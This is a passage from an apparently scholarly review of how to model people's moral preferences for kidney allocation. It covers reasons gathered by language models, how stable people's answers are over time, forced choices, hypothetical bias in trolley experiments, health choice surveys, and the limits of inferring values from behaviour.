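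A language model can also collect reasons by interviewing people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues had a model ask users open-ended questions or invent borderline cases for them to judge. One of the topics was when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model often predicted users' later judgements better from these answers than from instructions the users had written or examples they had labelled. This is encouraging for kidney surveys, but the bread question does not involve choosing between patients with competing claims.

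In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a language model interviewed 500 Americans about what a chatbot should pay attention to in difficult conversations, such as one with someone seeking advice about abortion. It summarised each person's values, and participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. About 89% felt the process represented them well. This is evidence that people endorse the summaries, but not that the summaries predict their choices.

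For kidney allocation, an interviewer could follow up on answers that remain ambiguous under a fitted model. For instance, it could ask a respondent who counts obesity against patients about genetic obesity. But such a question also suggests an answer, so researchers would need a control group that skips the interview.

A fair test of whether reasons help would use the same people, choices and unseen cases for every version of the model. One version would get only the choices, and another would also get each person's own reasons. Two more versions would help to interpret any improvement. In one, the reasons would come from a different respondent who had made the same choices. If these worked as well as the person's own, the model would be learning from explanations in general and not from anything particular to the person. In the other, a language model would write the reasons, as in the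 work by Just and colleagues. If those worked as well, there would be little point in asking people to write their own.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

A language model can usually write a fluent argument for either side. In V1, it could defend A by citing B's convictions or defend B by citing the children. The quality of the argument is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, and even weaker evidence about whether a particular respondent would have reached it the same way.

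*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that models made different allocations from people even when both held a patient about equally responsible. If a respondent and a model both write that a patient "is responsible for his drinking", they may still disagree about who should get the kidney, because the sentence does not state how much responsibility should count.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasoning that five models wrote before choosing. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these trials, the reasoning acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. They see this as evidence of a reasoned commitment to fairness rather than a failure to connect responsibility with the decision.

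The texts show that the models can make that connection, but they are weaker evidence that the appeal to fairness caused the choice. A keyword-searching program did most of the labelling, and the researchers warn that its broadest fairness categories fit almost any defence of a random choice. For the two OpenAI models, the texts were explanations written for the reader, because the company does not release the models' internal reasoning. Even internal reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. GPT-4o's priorities changed when it could no longer see its previous answers, but an explanation of its choice would probably have mentioned age or drinking, not the missing answers.

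The research on introspection found similar faults in people's explanations, but a respondent's explanation and choice at least come from the same person. When a language model writes a reason on the respondent's behalf, it may produce what people with similar views tend to write, while its prediction depends on something else. A reader who finds the reason familiar may then trust the prediction more than its accuracy justifies.

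Researchers can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the model predicts that a respondent will choose B in V1 and explains that A's obesity makes surgery riskier. The researchers could add that the surgeons expect no extra risk for A. If the prediction stays the same, surgical risk probably did not decide it. They should then ask the respondent about the revised case, because a model's predictions can be consistent with its explanation and still be wrong about the person.

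## Inconsistent answers across repeated and related comparisons

In hard cases, a respondent often would not give the same answer on another day, though researchers assume she would when they check a model's prediction against her answer. She might pick B in V1 on Monday and A on Thursday. She can also be inconsistent without seeing any case twice, for instance by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Her answer may depend on which patient appears on the left, or on whether the table gives a 5% chance of rejecting the kidney or a 95% chance of keeping it. She may pick A when she has to choose, but give B the higher score when she rates the two separately. If she thinks neither patient has the better claim but has to name one anyway, she may name a different one each time.

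These problems need different remedies. Shuffling the patients' positions deals with a bias towards the patient shown on the left, but it doesn't help with a respondent who has changed her mind.

### The same case on different days

Keswani and colleagues measured changes of answer in the multi-session survey that included V1, using the six cases that they repeated in every session. The 404 participants' sessions were about two days apart on average. In U1, patient A would gain five more years of life, but B was better on the other seven features. V2, like V1, had two features in favour of each patient. In W1, four features favoured each patient. (The researchers describe U2 and W2 as having the same splits as U1 and W1, but their table of cases shows six features against two in U2 and five against three in W2.)

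For each participant and case, *response stability* is

number of times the participant gave their most frequent answer / number of times they saw the case

Someone who picks B in eight out of ten showings of V1 scores 0.8. The formula gives the share of answers that match the person's usual one, although the paper's text describes it as the share that deviate. The minimum is 0.5, but someone who answered by flipping a coin would usually score higher, because one option would usually come up more often by chance. Over ten showings, their average score would be 0.62.

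On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were most consistent for U1 and U2, and clearly less consistent for the V and W cases.

Some of the same researchers had found similar figures in two smaller studies, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants judged pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger study, with 52 usable participants, repeated three cases on which almost everyone agreed and three that divided people. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the first three and 86% to 88% of the time in the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated case.

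Accidental selections are a poor explanation for these changes. After each choice in that study, a window named the patient who was about to get the kidney and offered a chance to go back, which people took less than 2% of the time. Haste is also a poor explanation, because in all three divisive cases people took longer over answers that went against their usual one. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual one.

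### A ceiling on accuracy

Changed answers limit how well a model can predict. Suppose a respondent picks B in V1 80% of the time, and the modeller cannot tell when she will pick A. The highest expected accuracy is then 80%, which a model reaches by always predicting B, because any prediction of A has only a 20% chance of being right.

Two of her answers will agree even less often than that. If they are independent, both are B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are A with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. In general, someone who gives their usual answer with probability p agrees with themselves with probability

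p² + (1 − p)²

If this respondent is asked each question twice and gives the same answer both times for 68% of them, a model may still be able to predict their answers with more than 68% accuracy.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. Between the two sessions, 14% of judgements moved to the opposite side of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. These figures count disagreements between two answers, whereas the 6% to 20% in the kidney survey counts departures from a person's usual answer. If people's answers vary independently around a fixed view, 14% disagreement corresponds to only about 8% departures. The comparison is still rough, because another 11% of judgements moved to or from a neutral midpoint, which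 the kidney survey did not offer.

Each case has its own ceiling, so the ceiling for a whole test is an average across its cases. Most tests include many easy pairs, which raise the average. The ceiling also assumes that the modeller cannot predict when a respondent's answer will change. Suppose a respondent picks B the first eight times she sees V1, changes her mind, and picks A the last two times. Her stability is again 0.8, but a model with information about when she changed her mind could predict all ten answers.

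The limit that people's inconsistency places on accuracy may partly explain why flexible models were at most one percentage point more accurate than a weighted sum in the comparison by Cousins and colleagues. If that limit is a little over 90%, a model that captures people's rules better can barely improve on 90%.

### Wavering or a change of view

Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Answers were also less stable among people whose weights were spread over more features, and slightly less stable when people took longer to decide. They argue that instability is related to how people think, so it is not just random noise.

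But noise alone could produce the first pattern. In a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights, answers vary most when the two options score almost equally. The invented weights for V1 give A a probability of 0.475, so a respondent with those weights would give different answers on two occasions about half the time, even if her views stayed the same. Noise could also contribute to the second pattern, because a regression fitted to erratic answers tends to spread the weight over many features even if the person used only a few.

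Boerstler and colleagues also found that people changed their answers most when the scores were close. That is a particular problem for active learning, which often selects close cases.

To look for changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each session's answers. They then used the models from two sessions to judge 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected the agreement between them for chance:

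model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Sessions further apart in time tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Two models can disagree even if the respondent has not changed, because 60 answers give only rough estimates of eight weights. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating respondents who always followed the same strict ranking of features. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions of one simulated respondent agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but some of it could come from wavering on close calls, which the simulated respondents never did.

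Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so people seem to have agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. But this comparison tends to understate self-agreement, because the researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions, which leave much more room for estimation error.

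Keswani and colleagues went on to divide their participants into four groups, splitting them at the median of each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features at first, then relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first, then narrowed in the same way |
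| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and shifted weight between them |

Because the labels come from a split at the median, about half the participants are labelled unstable whatever their scores. The measure of model stability adds up the scores for successive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, someone who completed three sessions would have a lower total than an equally steady person who completed five. The measure of shifting weights is also a running total, so it can only go up. The strong upward trend in the last group (a correlation of 0.74 with session number) therefore partly results from how the measure is calculated, and the size of their shifts is better evidence than the trend.

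The models made the most errors on people who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person, the networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for this group than for the group that was stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Its input didn't identify whose answer it was predicting, so a person's consistency could do little to improve its predictions.

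If people's views were drifting, a model fitted to one session should become less accurate as time passes. This happened for the least stable group when the researchers trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not clearly when they trained on the second. The effect was small. In the paper's regression for networks trained on the first session, the error rate for this group starts at about 25% and rises by about four percentage points over the next four sessions. For the most stable group, it starts at about 15% and rises by about two points. Most of the difference between the groups was present from the start, which fits wavering better than a gradual change of view.

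### Cycles among three candidates

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, so at least one of the three answers has to count as a mistake under a Bradley-Terry model.

Someone who answers at random will produce such a cycle among three patients one time in four, on average. Three comparisons with two possible answers each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six of them put the patients in a consistent order, one for each possible ranking. The other two are cycles, one in each direction.

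People who have a ranking will also produce cycles occasionally. Suppose a respondent ranks A first, B second and C third, and each of her answers independently has an 80% chance of following that ranking. Her answers form a cycle if only the one comparing A with C departs from the ranking (probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128) or if only that one follows it (probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032). The total probability is 16%, so a single cycle is weak evidence that she has no ranking.

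Some rules reliably produce cycles, such as deciding by waiting time unless the difference is two years or less. Researchers could detect such a rule by repeating the same three comparisons, because the rule would produce a cycle in the same direction each time, while slips would produce it only occasionally.

The multi-session surveys are unsuitable for detecting cycles, because they mostly paired patients at random and did not compare the same three patients with each other. The survey by Freedman and colleagues is more useful because each participant judged all 28 pairs of eight profiles, which covers all 56 possible sets of three. Random answers would produce about 14 cycles per person, so a much lower count would be evidence that people had a ranking. But participants judged each pair only once, so the data cannot show whether any particular cycle would recur.

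### Layout, wording and ratings

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, note that question order and the set of options offered are known to affect the preferences people express. The shuffling in the multi-session kidney surveys stopped a preference for the left-hand patient from consistently helping A or B, but it also meant participants rarely saw exactly the same screen twice. Some answers may have changed because the layout did, for instance if people give more weight to whatever they read first. Researchers could measure this by keeping the layout fixed for half of the repeats, although participants would then be more likely to recognise the case.

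A respondent is inconsistent if she changes her answer when "5% chance of rejection" is reworded as "95% chance of keeping the kidney", since the facts are the same. Changing her answer may be consistent if the new wording adds that a patient's obesity is genetic, because that is a new fact about the patient.

Ratings can also conflict with choices. Researchers could ask for each patient's priority on a scale from 0 to 100 and see who scores higher, instead of asking who should get the kidney. Ratings register small changes that choices miss. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, which used a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed between the two sessions, but only 14% crossed the midpoint.

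Economists have compared the two methods for decades using gambles. People often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some economists conclude that people have no stable preferences and form new ones for each task. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern when one task is noisier than the other.

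The same argument applies to choices between patients. Suppose a respondent slightly favours patient A over patient B and chooses A 90% of the time, but her ratings are more erratic and put A ahead only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, she will choose A but rate B higher 36% of the time, and choose B but rate A higher only 6% of the time. Choosing would appear to bias her towards A, even though both tasks measure the same slight preference.

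O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on gambles. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only about 20% of them. They then ran a more demanding test, using data from experiments in which the same people did both tasks. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of these 84 datasets, but neither task consistently made people look more cautious. A rejection could also mean that their assumptions about noise were wrong. Their results may not apply to moral judgements, but they are a good reason to collect choices and ratings from the same respondents before deciding that either method is biased.

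### Indecision forced into a choice

McElfresh and colleagues gave two groups the same 15 kidney cases. One group could answer "flip a coin", and the other had to choose a patient. The table shows the total votes for whichever patient was more popular in each case.

| | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Choice required (60 people) | 751 | 149 | |

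People who had to choose between the two patients gave the more popular one 83% of their votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient's share was 89% if the flips are ignored and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, so neither method recovers the 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have split about 70 to 30 in favour of the more popular patient. Many of them probably leaned towards one patient but did not think this preference should decide who got the kidney.

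Forced choices can make a small difference look important. Across their studies, McElfresh and colleagues found that when two patients differed only in having three or four drinks a week, the overwhelming majority of people who had to choose picked the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. In a Bradley-Terry model, near-unanimous choices imply a large difference in score. If 95% of forced choices favoured the lighter drinker, the estimated difference would be ln(95/5), or about 2.9, even though most people thought one drink a week was too little to decide the matter.

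To model indecision directly, the researchers treated the coin flip as a third answer with a score of its own. In one version, people flip a coin when the patients are too close to separate. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability of a flip is

e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

where a larger λ means a more hesitant respondent. In V1, d is −0.1 under the invented weights. If λ is 1, the respondent flips a coin with probability 0.57. If A's lead were 3, the probability would be only 0.12.

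Other versions represent different reasons for hesitating. A respondent may hesitate because both patients have strong claims, because neither claim seems strong enough, or because each patient is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues fitted these models to the answers of 106 people who had chosen the coin flip at least once in 40 comparisons. The version based on close scores fitted best for 27% of them, and the version based on two strong claims for 21%. The version based on conflicting features was not the best fit for anyone, which is surprising because cases like V1 often feel difficult for that reason. Each person's fit used only 20 answers, so these classifications are uncertain.

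Some of the changed answers in the multi-session surveys may have come from undecided respondents who had to choose because there was no coin-flip option. A respondent who thinks A and B have equal claims in V1 may pick one arbitrarily each time, which makes her answers look unstable even though her view has not changed.

### Evidence that moral trade-offs can be coherent

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues found much more consistency in a different kind of dilemma (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 2022). They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose no bombing, maximum bombing or, in most versions, something in between. They judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake,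 first with one background story and then with another.

The researchers tested whether a single ranking of outcomes could explain all 21 of a person's answers. No single ranking fits if, for example, someone chose outcome X when Y was available, but in another version chose Y when an outcome better than X was available. Depending on the story, 71% to 78% of participants had no violations, while random answers produced a median of 61 violations. Some people passed because they always chose the same extreme, which can never produce a violation. But even among those who chose compromises, about 60% had no violations.

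Answers also shifted sensibly with the background story. For instance, people tended to accept more civilian deaths when the civilians had supported the war than when they had opposed it. Across all the versions, 69% of participants never shifted in the opposite direction.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that moral judgements are mostly noise, but they are compatible with the kidney findings. The war survey took about 15 minutes and involved only two quantities, both numbers of lives. Participants never saw the same version twice with the same story, so the survey could not measure whether they would change their answer to the same case. Someone could weigh soldiers against civilians consistently during the survey and weigh them differently a week later. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind constructs a ranking for each situation and then discards it, which would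 allow such changes.

Psychologists disagree about the mental process behind these answers, though for a modeller the process matters less than the answers' consistency. Joshua Greene, who explains moral dilemmas as a contest between emotion and reasoning, replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond in *Reply to Greene* that the theory cannot explain why the compromises were so consistent, and that he does not dispute this.

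### Reflection or fatigue

In the multi-session survey, the two groups with stable answers came to focus on fewer features over time. A respondent might, for example, count years gained, children and obesity in her first session but decide almost entirely by years gained by the fifth. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. Respondents may have been tired after hundreds of comparisons and looked only at the feature that mattered most to them. Or making the choices may have helped them work out what they thought and led them to conclude that the other features should not count.

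Both explanations predict the same choices, so a model fitted to those choices will show the same falling weights on children and obesity under either one. Response times do not distinguish between the explanations, because people answer faster both when they are bored and when they have made up their minds. The respondents who kept using many features are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a settled view yet, or they may prefer to consider each case afresh because so much is at stake.

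Researchers could give some participants shorter sessions or longer breaks, and if those people narrowed their focus less, fatigue would be a likely cause. But this group-level finding would not show whether a particular respondent had been tired or had reconsidered, which a modeller needs to know before deciding which of that respondent's answers to use.

Asking for a reason when an answer changes could show why it changed. Suppose the respondent picks B in V1 in one session and A in the next. If she says she no longer holds obesity against people because it is often genetic, she has probably changed her view. If she says she missed the row about violent crimes the first time, the earlier answer was a mistake. If she says it could go either way, she may be undecided and would have flipped a coin. The model needs a different correction in each case, although the two choices are the same.

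If researchers tell a participant that she has contradicted herself before asking why, she may feel pressed to defend the change and invent a reason for it. It would be better to ask for a reason each time she sees the case, before mentioning her earlier answer, and then compare the two reasons. Participants who kept the same answer should get the same questions, because their reasons may vary just as much.

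Even a sincere explanation may be wrong, so researchers should test it on new cases. If the respondent has stopped counting obesity against patients, obesity should also have little effect on her choices between other patients in later sessions, including choices she makes after a rest.

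## Survey answers compared with real decisions

The public does not allocate organs, so a respondent who gives an opinion on V1 will almost certainly never have to decide which real patient gets a kidney. Researchers therefore have no later behaviour to compare with her survey answer, and can't use this obvious check on whether she means what she says.

Transplant professionals make real decisions, but their records don't show how they would choose between two patients, which is what the surveys measure. When a transplant team accepts or declines an offer, the record is a yes or no about one patient and one kidney. The rules also prevent professionals from acting on much of what they may believe. A surgeon who thinks that a patient's three children ought to count cannot move that patient up the list, so her record might show no effect of children even if they mattered a great deal to her.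 She may also be deciding at night without the charts, or worrying about a lawsuit.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments and health surveys about other kinds of decision.

### Shocks that people believed were real

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people choose in a survey and what they would choose if the choice had consequences. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) explains that this bias can arise because respondents don't have to act on their answers.

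Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared what people said they would do with what people did in a dilemma about harming one mouse to spare five. In a laboratory, 192 students, one at a time, were shown an electroshock machine connected to two cages. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other cage. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

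Of the students who faced real mice, 16% did not spare the five by pressing the button, compared with 34% of those who imagined the choice. All the students had also rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one for the sake of several in ten similar written dilemmas. Among those who imagined the mice, each extra point on this scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. Among those who faced real mice, the factor was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1 (no relationship). Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

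The data do not support so firm a conclusion. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the 1.35, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with one as strong as in the imagined version. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, reply to critics that their study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a relationship that strong, but this is hard to reconcile with so wide an interval. Also, students who faced real mice had rated the written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while those given the imagined version apparently did both in one sitting, which would tend to make their answers agree.

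On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come, though only 12 were completely sure, and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Answers to the written dilemmas did not determine who pressed the button, but they did predict how people felt about the real decision. Those who approved more of sacrificing one reported less doubt and less discomfort.

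A later experiment used people instead of mice. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes three people sitting with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom would get a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did, which is more encouraging for survey researchers than the mouse study.

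Each participant made this choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the harm more fairly. A measure of response stability would count these people as inconsistent, although they had a good reason to switch. A clinician might similarly favour an older patient this week because a younger one got the last kidney. Kidney surveys present each pair of patients in isolation, so the answers would not show the effect of earlier allocations.

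Some mismatch between survey answers and actions would appear even without hypothetical bias. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of moral-dilemma research, calls the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured both the judgement and the behaviour only once. If a respondent's survey answer and her real decision each match her settled view 85% of the time, independently of each other, they will disagree about a quarter of the time, even though her view is the same in both settings. Two answers to a repeated survey case would disagree just as often. Researchers therefore need to know how often people contradict themselves within the survey before they can tell how much of a mismatch comes from the stakes.

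The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. People were more willing to harm one mouse for the sake of five when the mice were real. But Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and others in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money in reality than in a hypothetical version. A modeller can't correct survey answers with a standard adjustment if real stakes make people more concerned with total harm in one setting and more selfish in another.

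The difference may come from vividness rather than stakes, since a real cage of mice is more vivid than a paragraph about one. Virtual reality can make a dilemma vivid without adding real stakes. Bostyn and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person in virtual reality than on paper, which suggests that vividness matters. But *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a more recent review, describes an experiment with 119 people that found no clear difference between virtual reality and other methods.

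### Surveys that predict people's own health choices

Health economists have more data on this question, because their respondents often go on to face the choice they were asked about. They use *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose between options described by a few features, as in the kidney comparisons. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, found 14 studies that compared predictions from such surveys with what people did, and pooled the results of ten. Most concerned vaccination, screening or treatment.

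The surveys correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who later accepted the service, but only 52% of those who didn't. Suppose 100 people are offered a vaccine and 50 take it. A survey with these error rates would correctly identify about 45 of the 50, but would also wrongly predict that 24 of the others would take it, giving a forecast of 69 vaccinations. Getting a vaccine takes more time than saying yes in a survey, and it may hurt. Quaife and colleagues' earlier analysis of six studies found almost the same accuracy for people who accepted (88%) and even lower accuracy for those who didn't (34%). The studies varied a great deal, so the newer figure of 52% could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%.

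These results have limited relevance to kidney allocation. In V1, both answers give someone a kidney, so there is no equivalent of agreeing to a vaccine and then not turning up. The respondents in these studies were also choosing for themselves. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) describes the economist John Harsanyi's distinction between *personal* preferences, which reflect the interests of a person and those close to them, and *moral* preferences. A survey could predict one kind well and the other badly.

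Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the 14 studies tested whether the trade-offs people made in a survey matched the ones they made in reality. Researchers can predict that someone will accept a screening test without knowing how she weighs its accuracy against its discomfort. But a kidney model consists almost entirely of trade-offs, such as how many children a patient must have to offset one conviction. Even the best evidence from health surveys therefore does not test the most important part of these models.

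### Professionals and the public

Another possible shortcut is to compare the public's answers with those of people who work in health care. Buhr, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*, surveyed 1,067 laypeople and 478 health professionals between May and September 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. Participants rated their agreement with statements about allocating life support in a crisis, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree).

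| Statement | Laypeople | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| The policy should save as many lives as possible | 9.04 | 8.76 |
| Hospitals should take life support from patients less likely to survive and give it to those more likely to survive | 5.40 | 6.41 |

Almost everyone endorsed saving the most lives, but many hesitated over the measures this could require. Professionals were more willing than laypeople to move life support from one patient to another, but less willing to make exceptions to the rules for particular groups.

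The professionals, like the other group, answered a survey, so their answers don't record what happens in hospitals. The one-point difference compares the two groups' answers and doesn't measure the gap between what people say and what they do. It would still be one point if everyone in both groups acted exactly as they answered, and it would be zero if the groups gave identical answers, even if neither would act on them. Measuring the gap requires answers and decisions from the same people.

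Most of the professionals in this survey would not have made such decisions. Only 126 were physicians, and 24 of those specialised in critical care. Participants came through social media and partner organisations, so neither group represents the wider population. One comment hints at a gap between survey answers and real decisions. A respondent who seems to have been a clinician wrote that they "probably would have great difficulty implementing these measures" if they worked with hospital inpatients.

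It isn't clear that laypeople and professionals have consistently different priorities. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, the odds that a physician would put the sickest patient first in one scenario were about half those for a layperson. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) cites an Australian survey about kidneys in which the public's top priorities mostly concerned equity and the professionals' mostly concerned utility. But Bunnik also cites British and German studies in which laypeople or patients favoured saving the most lives or choosing those likely to live longest. She concludes there is little evidence of a general difference.

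### What clinicians' records contain

A direct test would be to ask clinicians for their priorities and compare their answers with their past decisions. Such comparisons are hard to find. Bunnik's review contains some indirect evidence about what clinicians do, but it describes patterns across many hospitals, not individual clinicians' choices.

Hardly anyone thinks that ethnicity should affect who gets an organ, yet Bunnik reports that doctors in the United States are less likely to refer Black patients for transplant evaluation, which affects who reaches the waiting list. This disparity is good evidence that the system does not follow a principle most people in it would endorse, but weaker evidence about what any particular doctor values. Some doctors may be biased, but patients may also differ in how early they see a specialist or whether they have the social support that hospitals look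 for.

Records of real decisions also depend on the rules in force. In 2018, the United States changed its rules for donor hearts to help patients at high risk of dying on the waiting list, including those on short-term mechanical heart support. The use of such support then increased, though by different amounts at different hospitals. One explanation is that some doctors chose the treatment partly because it moved their patients up the list. If so, a model trained on these records would treat a response to the new incentive as a change in doctors' views about who needed the support.

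Rules can also make it impossible to check survey answers against real decisions. Laypeople and professionals in Buhr and colleagues' survey agreed that age should not affect who gets life support. But a federal civil rights office already prohibits allocating such resources directly by age, so clinicians who disagreed would have had to follow the same policy. The researchers add that if hospitals can't move life support between patients, a policy meant to save the most lives becomes first come, first served. It would then look from the records as if clinicians care about who arrived first, even if none of them do.

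### One decision, many explanations

Removing the rules would not completely solve the problem. If a clinician who is free to choose picks a 45-year-old over a 68-year-old who has waited equally long, many combinations of values and ways of deciding could have led to that choice.

| What the clinician values | How she reaches the decision |
|---|---|
| The most years of life gained | She estimates the years correctly |
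| The most years of life gained | She underestimates how long a healthy 68-year-old will live |
| Equal treatment at every age | She fears a lawsuit if a riskier operation goes wrong |
| Equal treatment at every age | She is tired and follows an old habit |
| Giving the kidney to the older patient | She always does the opposite of what she values |

A program meant to serve her values should copy her in the first case. In the second, it should give more kidneys to healthy older patients than she does. In the third and fourth, it should ignore age.

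The last row is absurd, but it illustrates a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair: a *reward function* R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her *policy* π, meaning what she does in each situation, where

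p(R) = π

The observer has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from the person's policy π. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward function fits if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and does whatever the person does. More data won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

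Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help either. A realistic account of the clinician takes a long program because it has to describe her values and her biases separately. An account in which she values nothing and just follows her policy is shorter. An account in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as long as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the behaviour is identical. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short.

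Models fitted to survey choices have the same problem. A Bradley-Terry model assumes that a respondent usually picks the patient she scores higher. If every invented weight for V1 had the opposite sign, and the respondent usually picked the patient she scored *lower*, the probability of choosing A would still be 0.475. This reversed version is implausible, but the choices alone don't rule it out.

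Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need *normative assumptions*, claims about a person's values or reasoning that cannot be learned from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions, which makes the problem less alarming in practice. For example, hardly anyone would dispute that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, and assuming this is enough to eliminate the last row of the table.

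The other rows are harder to separate. Researchers could give the clinician an accurate forecast for the 68-year-old and see whether she changes her mind. If she does, she had probably misjudged the patient's prospects. If she doesn't, she may value youth for its own sake, or she may not believe the forecast. Asking for her reasons would help only if we assume that what people say about themselves is usually true, because giving a reason is also behaviour that needs explaining. Even then, people disagree about whether favouring the young is a bias or a reasonable moral view, and researchers couldn't settle that by studying her decisions.

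Choices in the mouse experiment also may not reveal the reasons behind them. Researchers often label people who sacrifice one to save five as utilitarian reasoners. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this practice, points out that someone trying to do the most good can choose not to sacrifice the one by mistake. The students who left the five mice to the shock may have objected to harming the sixth, or they may have frozen for 20 seconds.

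### Stakes and constraints

Real decisions may deserve more trust than survey answers because people have a reason to think hard about them. The clinician will meet the patient she passes over, or the patient's family, and may have to defend her choice to colleagues. She also knows things about her patients that an eight-row table leaves out. A survey respondent faces no consequences for a generous or severe answer, and may choose the one that makes her look good. Bostyn and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why imagined and real choices differed.

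People can still be biased when the stakes are high, and high stakes add pressures that have little to do with who ought to get the kidney. Surveys leave out lawsuits, allocation rules and missing charts, so there are fewer possible explanations when a respondent picks the younger patient. Researchers can also use surveys to vary one feature at a time, including features the official ranking doesn't use, such as whether a patient has dependents.

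Survey answers are the better starting point for a model meant to help write allocation rules. A model trained on allocation records would mostly learn the existing rules, along with any bias in how patients reach the list, and its output would then seem to confirm that clinicians agree with those rules. Real decisions are more useful for checking particular claims. If transplant teams say they would accept a higher-risk patient who had waited ten years, but decline every offer for such patients, researchers should find out why before relying on the answer.

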